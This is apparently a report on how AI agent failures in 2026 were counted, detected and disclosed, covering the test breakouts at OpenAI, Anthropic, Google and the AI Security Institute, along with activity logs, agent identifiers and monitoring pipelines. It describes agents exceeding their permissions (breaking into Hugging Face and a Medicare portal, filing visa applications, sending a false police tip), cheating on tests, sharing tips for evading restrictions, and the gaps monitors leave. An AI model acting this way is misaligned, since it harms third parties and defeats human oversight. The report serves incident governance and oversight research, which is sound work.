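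The cheating did not always carry over to later problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%). This difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All the tasks were programming problems and most of the first cheats were planted, so the experiments do not measure how often such a chain starts among agents at work in companies.

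They do show why checking agents one at a time can miss the problem. A company that tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would see it follow the rule in 93% of runs. When the model joins a team, only what it reads changes. If an investigator later examined each agent's activity log separately, the violations would look unrelated. The investigator would have to compare the logs to see that all the agents had opened the same file.

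Suppose ten agents in an accounts office share a list of completed payments. One agent alters a purchase record to match an invoice, and the payment software marks the invoice as accepted. The other nine can now read on the list how to do the same. Suspending the first agent would leave its example there for the others to copy.

### What a rising count can mean

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 reported incidents in the month ending 12 November 2025 and 319 in the month ending 12 March 2026, 4.9 times as many. They began with 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting a problem, and included an image or a link to a chat. One language model discarded about 95% of these, and another scored the remaining 183,420 on a nine-point scale. A score of 5 meant there was clear evidence that pointed more to scheming or related behavior than to a mundane error. Removing duplicates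 from the 895 posts that scored 5 or higher left 698 incidents. On a test set of 52 posts, the second model's scores matched the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts' scores matched each other.

The expected count is *npd*, where *n* is again the number of uses, *p* the failure rate and *d* the share of failures that reach the count. A 4.9-fold rise in the count shows only that *npd* has grown. If use tripled and *d* rose by 60%, the count would grow 4.8-fold with no change in the failure rate. If use doubled and *d* stayed the same, a 4.9-fold rise would mean that the failure rate had risen about 2.5-fold. Nobody has a figure for *n*, and *d* depends on whether users notice a failure, whether they post about it, and whether the search finds the post. A single viral story can change how often users notice and post about failures within days.

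Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for changes in public attention by measuring the volume of discussion. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold over the period, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, which makes it less likely that the rise in incidents came from more discussion alone. But neither measure tracks how much people use agents, and users may also have learned to post better evidence. The researchers accept that heavier use of agents, or more attention to well-documented cases, could explain part of the increase.

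Later figures cast doubt on a steady upward trend. The centre now runs a Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, and it too relies on posts on X, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports. July's total was slightly below the 319 for the month to 12 March, although headlines called it a record. If the method stayed the same, the count fell by half and then recovered within five months. Use of agents is unlikely to have fallen and risen so sharply, so changes in the models, public attention or reporting habits probably explain much of the swing.

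Databases that draw on news reports produce very different numbers. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, including incidents that did not involve agents. The observatory counted 464 in June and July alone. Totals also depend on what counts as one entry. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry in that organisation's incident monitor, but it covers the whole study of nearly 700 cases. Some of the sources are not independent. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that reclassifies reports from the AI Incident Database, so a trend that appears in both has only one source.

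None of these counts would include an agent whose activity nobody recognised or reported. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers looking for traces of agents found likely activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Much of this lacks independent confirmation.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. Individual reports may be wrong, but a cluster of similar ones can help a regulator decide what to investigate. To learn how common a reaction is, the regulator also needs to know how many people took the medicine. For hosted agents, the closest equivalent is the number of tasks they attempt, which the companies that run them know.

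## How the agent breakouts of 2026 came to light

In 2026, agents that several developers were testing acted on real outside systems that the tests were not meant to touch. These breakouts are the best available evidence of how quickly people find such failures and whom they tell. A failure in a test should be easier to find and report than one at a customer's business, because the developer usually sets the task, controls the computers and keeps the activity logs.

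### Who noticed

OpenAI learned of the best-known breakout from its victim, Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised part of the platform. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face took days to detect the attack and alerted the FBI. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that autonomous agents had attacked it, but neither company yet knew that they were OpenAI's.

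*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the next few days from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. After the announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI identified an attack on its own research systems, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then realised that the attacker was its own agents and told the public the next day.

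OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal system, and they took the system offline. The leaders of incident response did not know how significant the messages between agents were. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

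OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 test runs for evidence that its models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests*. The review found three cases, and on 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by 9 September, the date of its own assessment of the incidents.

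The UK's AI Security Institute discovered its case when general network monitoring picked up unusual traffic during a test of seven models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute identified 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious sequence, an agent used fake identities to press a maintainer of a real open-source project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm to anyone. It published its findings on 4 August, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic member of the US House.

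In May, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a test run by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates the cybersecurity abilities of AI models. Irregular notified the laboratories concerned in late July, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them, and said that the model had stopped each time after identifying the company as real. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Irregular traced the case to the same security issues behind similar incidents at other developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents linked to Irregular.

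OpenAI found another breakout while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Someone had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, as a user might. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal of another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported on 24 September that the public had learned of the breach from the Australian government.

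Independent researchers with no connection to the test or the affected website discovered one case. On 4 September, they reported that thousands of OpenAI's agents had posted some 18,000 messages to DSEwiki, a German programming wiki that anyone could edit. The agents had used it to swap answers to test questions and advice on getting around their restrictions. One of the researchers, Sydney Von Arx, said the team believed that OpenAI had known and failed to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the researchers had refused to show it the findings before publication, and that it had mentioned such incidents in a recent report, according to Malay Mail.

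In October, Anthropic disclosed incidents that involved no break-in. In one, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, and the department processed none of them. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), Anthropic itself reported this to the government. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August.

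The other case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random webpages. One page belonged to a site where the public can send the Philadelphia police tips about unsolved killings. The model submitted an invented tip, posing as someone who might know about the case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

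### How long each step took

The table gives the date of each step, with a dash where a date is missing. Dates for the Medicare case are in Australian time, so the breach is listed as 19 June, though it was 18 June in the United States. The last column counts from the first day of the event, or gives a range where only the month is known.

| Case | Event | Detection | Affected party told | Authority told | Public told | Days from event to public |
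|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 19 July (OpenAI) | 20 July | FBI, by Hugging Face: — | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | 5; 10 |
| Anthropic's first three cases | At least one in June | Late July | — | — | 30 July | 30–59 for the June case |
| UK AI Security Institute | — | — | — | Institute is itself a government body | 4 August | — |
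| Gemini and three companies | May | Late July | — | — | 18 September | 110–140 |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (Services Australia) | 24 September | 97 |
| US visa applications | May (1); August (19) | — | By 9 October | By 9 October (same body) | By 9 October | Up to 131–161; up to 39–69 |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October | Early October (same body) | 9 October | 83 |

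Hoefer points out that such a case has more than one interval to measure, and the Medicare breach and the police tip show why it helps to time each step separately. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after the Medicare breach. Its security team had documented the breach within 54 days, and the company then took at least another 29 to tell the agency. The police tip also took 83 days to become public, but at least 65 of those passed before Anthropic noticed it. The police and the public both knew within about two and a half weeks after that.

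Police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). But for most of that time, the company hadn't found the tip. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have done little to speed up the report to police, though it would have brought the Medicare warning forward by nearly four weeks. Only better detection could have shortened the rest of either delay.

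Late detection also allowed failures to recur. If Anthropic had caught the visa application in May and corrected the test, it could have prevented the nineteen in August. At least one of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July happened in June, a month after Gemini's. OpenAI had 46 days between the first signs of unauthorised internet access on 26 May and the start of the attack on Hugging Face.

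OpenAI said it delayed for 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The affected agency could have started work knowing only which system had a weakness and that somebody had already used it.

The warning then moved slowly through the Australian government. OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff first saw it in a daily check almost 36 hours later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, found that the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the warning nine days after it arrived. Services Australia told the country's signals intelligence agency on 15 September but did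 not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to a summary of press coverage in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Even if OpenAI had reported the breach promptly, the warning could have taken days to reach someone able to coordinate a response.

In Google's case, the known part of the delay came after detection. Irregular told the laboratories in late July, and the public found out seven or eight weeks later. Google says it made sure the three companies knew, but the date it did so is not public. It is also unclear whether Google told any authority.

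### Different causes, one missing safeguard

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected in August that people were lumping together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. Anthropic's and Meta's tests had been connected to the internet by accident. The AI Security Institute had allowed internet access on purpose and had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the models' full abilities.

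These differences call for different remedies. A stronger sandbox might have contained OpenAI's agents, and checking the network settings before each run would have helped Anthropic and Meta. Neither would have helped the institute, whose agents had internet access by design and needed limits on what they could do with it. But Martin told Scientific American that in every case, "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored."

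OpenAI's tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and people investigated both. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that the company missed and others that it failed to act on. More monitoring tools would help with the missed signs, but acting on signs requires staff who recognise what an alert means and have the authority to stop a test. The institute found its case through general monitoring, but it had nothing built to follow the agents' actions in real time.

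Martin's point is stronger if monitoring includes a person who watches and can intervene. The cases that became public after he spoke also support it, because no one stopped the agents as they acted. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in old records, and the police tip went unnoticed for more than two months.

It is still unclear whether anyone had an early chance to stop Anthropic's models. On 10 August, the office of Rep. Casar asked the company whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen anomalous activity in the test environments before 23 July. In a follow-up letter, the office said that Anthropic's reply had not addressed the question, and asked again. It also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and who was responsible for reading them.

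### How much the disclosures disclosed

There is a good case that disclosure worked. OpenAI named itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack one day after making the connection, and 36 days later it published a long technical report. Much of the evidence against the company comes from that report, including the alerts that its staff did not act on. OpenAI also let outside investigators, including the evaluation organisation METR, examine the agents' behaviour. Anthropic looked for failures that no one had accused it of, and reported the visa applications to the government on its own initiative.

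One disclosure also led to others. Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search 141,000 runs and OpenAI to review its earlier runs, where it found the Medicare breach. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that Anthropic's disclosures about government systems then led the White House to demand that developers disclose such incidents immediately.

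Some of the early accounts were incomplete or wrong. According to The Record, OpenAI at first did not say what data its agents had accessed or for how long. Hugging Face soon published a post-mortem whose records supported OpenAI's explanation that the agents had been looking for test answers, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such corrections are not a sign of failure if they are dated, because readers can then see what each company knew and when. This standard is fair for a fast-moving investigation, and a company that fears looking inconsistent has a reason to wait, as OpenAI did with Australia.

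The opposing argument is that the public mostly learned what companies chose to disclose or what others exposed. Google had known about Gemini's break-ins for weeks and confirmed them only after a newspaper had the story. The Australian government announced the Medicare breach, and the Philadelphia police announced the false tip. The public might not have learned about the wiki if Von Arx and colleagues had not investigated. Fischer and Presta conclude that companies now decide how, when and what to report. They add that when OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, the office judged the disclosure insufficient.

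California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, gives some idea of how much may be missing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) gives the same number but describes the events as escapes from containment, which is a narrower claim.

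Reports differ on how many of these events OpenAI had made public. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) puts the number at 27, and Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) puts it at 28. Either way, the public had heard of at most about a third of the cases. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents it knows about.

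These are allegations by a party trying to win a case, and a loss of control could be as minor as an agent opening a webpage its test did not allow. A company might reasonably leave fifty such events out of its public reports. But outsiders can't tell whether the undisclosed cases are trivial without at least a short description of each.

The published reports are detailed enough for other developers to learn from, and OpenAI was unusually frank about its own mistakes in its report. But readers cannot tell from these reports how many breakouts happened, how many the companies detected, or whether the published ones are typical. Detailed reports on individual breakouts cannot replace a complete list, even one where most entries are a single line.

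### From tests to ordinary use

OpenAI cautions against reading too much into these failures. The models in the Hugging Face attack ran without the cybersecurity safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that its products have, and the model that carried out most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The company argues that its production safeguards would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Anthropic said in its defence, in a statement quoted by PBS, that developers test models before release because they don't yet know what the models can do. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved.

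The published numbers are a poor guide to failure rates in ordinary use, because they come from runs that don't resemble routine work such as paying invoices. The AI Security Institute found out-of-scope actions in about 8% of its runs, which had open internet access and no filters. Anthropic initially found three incidents in more than 141,000 runs, or roughly one in 47,000, but it was searching for a particular fault in environments that should have had no internet connection.

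Mitchell's objection fits some cases better than others. Nobody asked the agents in the visa, police and Medicare cases to hack anything. They were filling in forms, browsing websites and researching public spending, tasks people give consumer agents every day. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, was already available to the public. In some of the institute's runs, agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, thinks similar conduct in several developers' models points to a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training.

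Deployed agents have overreached in similar ways, with smaller consequences. In August, a man told his AI assistant to book a gym class. According to Tuquero, the agent booked classes several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed, removed another person from a waiting list and moved the man up a place. Like the model that filed the visa applications, it affected someone who had no part in the task.

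We can learn more from the breakouts about how failures are detected than about how often they happen. OpenAI and Anthropic could search for old failures because they had kept records of their test runs. A provider of hosted agents could search its customers' tasks in the same way if it keeps the logs and its privacy rules allow it. Its live safeguards might also catch some failures sooner. If an agent runs on a user's own computer, there may be no records to search, and detection would then depend on the people affected. Hugging Face's security team noticed the attack within days, but Services Australia did not know about its breach until OpenAI emailed it 83 days later.

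## Monitoring, activity logs and agent identifiers

An ordinary web request doesn't show whether a person or an agent sent it, or who is responsible for the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines visibility as information about who uses agents, and where, why and how, and describes three ways to increase it. Agent identifiers show other parties that they are dealing with an agent, real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen, and activity logs keep a record for later.

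### Agent identifiers

The simplest identifier is a line in the header of a web request, where a browser already gives its name and version. Images can carry a watermark instead, although people can often remove it if they want to. The company that runs the agent attaches the identifier, and the bank, shop or website that receives it reads it. Someone has to decide which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it identifies the particular agent or shows only that an agent was involved. The bank might need to know which agent asked for the £840 transfer, while the print shop may only need to know that an agent wrote the email about it.

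Chan and colleagues propose linking the identifier to an "agent card". The card could describe the underlying model and its test results, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. If a regulator receives complaints that an agent is running a financial scam, and the payments carry an identifier, the regulator can look up the card and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down. A more detailed card makes this easier but reveals more about the user. If it included the user's name and goals, every shop the agent visited could add them to a customer profile.

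A plain header identifying an agent is easy to fake, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) found that only one of the 30 agents surveyed, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its web requests. OpenAI keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Its software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so the signature shows that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. It doesn't show whether the user authorised a particular purchase.

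NIST is working on that second problem. In February 2026 it requested comments on a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The proposed project would look for ways to trace an action to the agent that took it and then to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. It would adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password, and OpenID Connect, which confirms who has logged in. If the accounts agent uses the clerk's password, the bank can't distinguish its actions from the clerk's. With its own credential, the agent would be identifiable to the bank and could be limited to making small payments.

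NIST also asked about non-repudiation, which means that nobody can later deny having taken an action, and about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST staff then began a series of blog posts in August with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and continued it in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In November they were still presenting the public's feedback and their next steps, so a standard may not be finished soon.

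In September, Nvidia released its Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines software controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*). The controls cover an agent's identity, authority and access. A company can use such a product to manage its own agents, but a bank receives requests from agents built by many different developers and needs a format it can check regardless of who built the agent.

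Without identifiers, people who find a misbehaving agent may have nobody to contact. In October 2026 a volunteer documented a case for *Incident Investigations*, the non-profit Transluce's collection of agent activity found on the public internet. Agents had apparently used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner and answer a question from an AI test. One attempt spread its code over 42 web addresses. Transluce lists the model and operator as unknown, both for this case and for a set of searches through five historical newspaper archives.

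Agents can also use a false identity. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff during another organisation's evaluation. The agents reached no private data. Checking credentials can expose an impostor in a way that checking names cannot.

Identifiers are weakest for agents that people run on their own machines, because the user can edit the scaffolding and delete the header. Some commercial products also hide their agents, and Staufer and colleagues found six that present themselves as the Chrome browser and connect from home or local internet addresses. The maker of one, Browser Use, advertises that its agent browses "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself. A valid signature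 can therefore show that a visitor is a known agent, but a visitor without one may still be an agent. Websites could encourage signing by giving signed agents better access. Blocking every agent that identifies itself would give builders a reason to stop identifying their agents.

### Activity logs

When an AI agent sends a payment, the bank can use an identifier to find out whose agent it was, but only a log can show why the agent chose that account. A full log records the agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and any changes to its memory. The company running the agent can record all of this. The bank can record only the requests it receives, but it also knows what happened to the money afterwards, so someone reconstructing the payment would want both logs.

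Chan and colleagues argue that some harms take so long to appear that logs may have to be kept for longer than the agent itself. Their example is an agent that screens applicants, interviews them and makes the final hiring decision. A bias in its choices might become visible only after it has hired many people, or when someone compares several companies that use such agents.

Privacy is a reason to delete logs much sooner. Some businesses pay for AI services on the condition that the provider keeps no record of what they send. Under one such arrangement in 2024, Google kept logs for 72 hours. Anthropic's invented police tip went unnoticed for at least 65 days. If the company had deleted its logs after 72 hours, the record of the tip would have been gone two months before anyone looked for it.

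Logs are intrusive because agents do many different things for the same person. An agent that handles someone's email, shopping and medical appointments leaves a record of all three. Chan and colleagues write that information about agents "might be tantamount to information about the users". They add that agents may be easier to watch than people, since everything agents do passes through the company that runs them, and that governments or companies could abuse this. The accounts agent's log would also contain the printer's bank details and letters from customers, though neither the printer nor the customers agreed to the agent's terms of service.

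One remedy is to limit what each reader can see. A researcher might see only totals, and an auditor might see individual records without names. A regulator could get identifiable records by showing a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. These limits reduce casual snooping but do not remove the risk of keeping the data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that had been aggregated or stripped of names.

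If an agent runs entirely on a user's computer, any log is stored there too. The user can turn off logging or delete the log, and the agent may be able to delete it as well. Ash, the agent that wiped its own memory and configuration files at an impostor's request, could have erased a log stored in the same place. A log is more reliable evidence if it is stored where the agent cannot write to it.

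Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could help oversee large deployments that have no provider, because running thousands of agents takes a noticeable amount of computing power. This would not reveal a single agent running on a laptop, for which the only independent records would be those of the banks, shops and websites it dealt with.

### One payment through a monitoring pipeline

Real-time monitoring does not require a log. A messaging app can delete a harmful message as soon as it detects it, without keeping a copy, and software can stop an agent's payment without keeping a record. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by contributors from universities, civil society and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, describes automated systems that track an agent's behaviour, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or call in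 a person. Because no single check can catch everything, the report recommends checks before an action, during it, and across a series of steps.

Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI providers monitor their models. Fast filters screen the model's inputs and outputs. Slower classifiers then examine whatever the filters flagged, and other software periodically searches the stored logs. People review the resulting alerts.

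Suppose the printer's invoice is a forgery with a new account number, and the accounts office uses a hosted agent with all of these checks. The live filter has to run before the money leaves, so it works best with clear rules. It confirms that the agent may use the payment tool and that the PDF contains no hidden instructions. The account number is new, but suppliers do change banks, so the filter pauses the payment for the clerk to review. The clerk sees the right name and amount and approves it. The filter also flags the session for closer review.

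A few minutes later, a larger model reads the whole session. It compares the account number with the one in the agent's notes from July, finds that the invoice came from an unfamiliar email address, and raises an alert. The money may already have gone. The provider could have allowed time for this check by holding the first payment to any new account for an hour, but that would also have delayed payments to honest suppliers.

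At the end of the week, software searches the logs of all the provider's customers and finds that two other firms' agents have paid the same account. This search depends on stored logs, so customers who refuse logging get little monitoring beyond the live filter.

Finally, a person decides whether the alert is real, how serious it is and who should act on it. Three payments to one account could mean fraud, or just that three firms use the same printer. If it is fraud, someone must contact the bank and the other two firms. This step can fail even if the software works, as when OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping a flagged test in June 2026.

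Some problems appear only across many agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that a monitor could catch these by using identifiers to work out which agents have interacted, and raising an alarm when their combined activity crosses a threshold. This would be difficult if the agents belonged to different providers.

A user who runs an agent locally can install a live filter but also remove it, and there is no provider to compare that user's payments with other users'.

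### Why most alarms are false

A monitor for rare events produces mostly false alarms, even if it is very accurate. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 million agents each take 20 actions a day, and one action in a million is harmful. That makes 200 harmful actions out of 200 million each day. A monitor that flags 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would catch 198 of the 200 but raise about 200,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

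If a share *h* of actions is harmful, and the monitor flags a share *s* of harmful actions and a share *f* of harmless ones, then the share of alarms that are real is *hs* / (*hs* + (1 − *h*)*f*). Raising *s* from 99% to 100% would catch only two more harmful actions a day and remove no false alarms. To make half of the alarms real, the provider would have to cut *f* to about one in a million, a thousandth of its value in the example.

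If each alarm takes a reviewer two minutes, one person can check 240 in an eight-hour day, and the provider needs more than 800 reviewers. Each would see a real case about once every four working days. Reviewers who see real cases so rarely may well start to dismiss alarms without much thought.

The provider can instead check only the actions most likely to do damage. The Partnership on AI report bases the amount of checking an agent needs on three factors: the stakes of its actions, whether they can be reversed, and what the agent's design allows it to do. Its high-stakes examples include access to sensitive financial data and changes to critical code, while scheduling and summarising are low-stakes. It classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. Agents that choose their own tools and remember earlier sessions need more checking than agents with a fixed routine.

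Suppose 5% of the 200 million actions are high-risk by these criteria, including 180 of the 200 harmful ones. If the monitor checks only those 10 million actions, false alarms fall by 95%. The provider can then add a slower review that keeps 95% of the real alarms and dismisses 98% of the false ones.

| Invented example, per day | Harmful actions flagged, out of 200 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Reviewers needed |
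|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor checks every action | 198 | 200,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 830 |
| Monitor checks high-risk actions only | 178 | 10,000 | About 1 in 57 | About 40 |
| Slower review follows the high-risk check | 169 | 200 | Nearly 1 in 2 | 2 |

The provider now misses 31 harmful actions a day, up from two, but two people can properly examine every remaining alarm. This result assumes that the slower review does not make the same mistakes as the first monitor. If both use similar models, a forgery that gets past the first monitor may well get past the slower review too, and the slower review may confirm the first monitor's false alarms.

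The 20 harmful actions outside the high-risk group are hard to find by sampling because they are scattered among 190 million others. A reviewer picking actions at random would have to check 9.5 million to expect to find one. Some low-risk actions also cause harm only later. An agent that saves a wrong account number in its notes has only written a line of text, but next month's payment may rely on it. The Partnership on AI report therefore recommends checks across steps as well as on single actions.

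Alarms could also go to users instead of central reviewers. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing a suspicious action until the user approves it, as banks do with unusual payments. With 200,000 false alarms a day spread over 10 million agents, each user would get one about every 50 days, which most people could tolerate. But users can be wrong, like the clerk who approved the forged invoice. They also have little reason to stop an action that benefits them at someone else's expense. The man whose assistant moved him up the gym's waiting list, for example, might have gladly approved that.

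According to the Partnership on AI report, monitoring agents can cost about as much as running them, which is already expensive. A provider that monitored everything might have to charge nearly twice as much as one that monitored nothing, and customers would find it hard to see what they were paying for.

### Failures that people report first

Real monitors for AI services have missed far more than the invented monitor, which detects 99% of harmful actions. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services and 13.7% of those in Microsoft's other cloud services, and automated monitors reported the rest.

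Chen and colleagues offer several explanations. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service, and the monitors were less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 in other services. Users often had to report what the study calls invalid inference, in which the service returns a bad answer without any error. A monitor that counts error messages cannot detect this.

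In the closely studied sample of severe incidents, about half involved poor performance, such as slow responses or outages, and more than a third were failed deployments. Invalid inference accounted for 14.5%. Most of the incidents were therefore unlike an agent paying a forger, and the data come from one company and end before agents were in wide use. But an agent that pays the wrong account also returns a result without an error, so people may well have to report an even larger share of agent failures. The 38.3% also leaves out every incident that nobody noticed, so the monitors' true detection rate was lower than the remaining 61.7%.

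Only 11.0% of the alarms from Microsoft's AI monitors were false, compared with 99.9% in the invented example, mainly because Microsoft's monitors looked for outages rather than single bad payments. One monitor raised an alarm when more than 4% of requests failed within an hour. An outage produces hundreds of errors at once, so it is easy to tell from normal operation, whereas a bad payment looks much like a good one. Even so, 11.0% was almost three times the rate for Microsoft's other services and higher than the 6.6% for people's reports about AI services.

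Engineers resolved incidents faster when monitors had detected them than when people had reported them, partly because automatic alerts often came with diagnostic data and a link to instructions. A provider could get some of the same benefit from human reports by automatically attaching the session's log to each complaint, if the user agrees.

An outsider's complaint is harder to handle. The real printer, still waiting for its £840, has no session to attach and may not know that an agent was involved. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the companies that build and run AI systems may be unable to detect some incidents, especially those whose effects are spread over many people, unless the people affected report them. An identifier on the payment or the email would at least show the printer where to send its report.

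### What agent companies disclose

Outsiders cannot inspect most companies' monitors, so they depend on what the companies publish. The best survey of these disclosures is still the 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found that developers wrote plenty about what their agents could do and little about safety. For the second edition, Staufer and colleagues studied fewer agents in more depth. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, as of 31 December 2025, in six categories: the product, the company and its accountability, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, and safety and evaluation.

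Safety had the largest gaps. Of the 240 safety fields, eight for each of the 30 agents, 135 were empty. Companies disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's report on a system's abilities and risks) that covered the agent itself rather than just the model inside it. This matters because the same model can behave differently with other tools, permissions and memory.

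Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had it in one. Agents for business use were missing 66% of their safety information, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. Companies that sell agent-building platforms can't anticipate every use, and they often leave safeguards to customers who cannot inspect the model.

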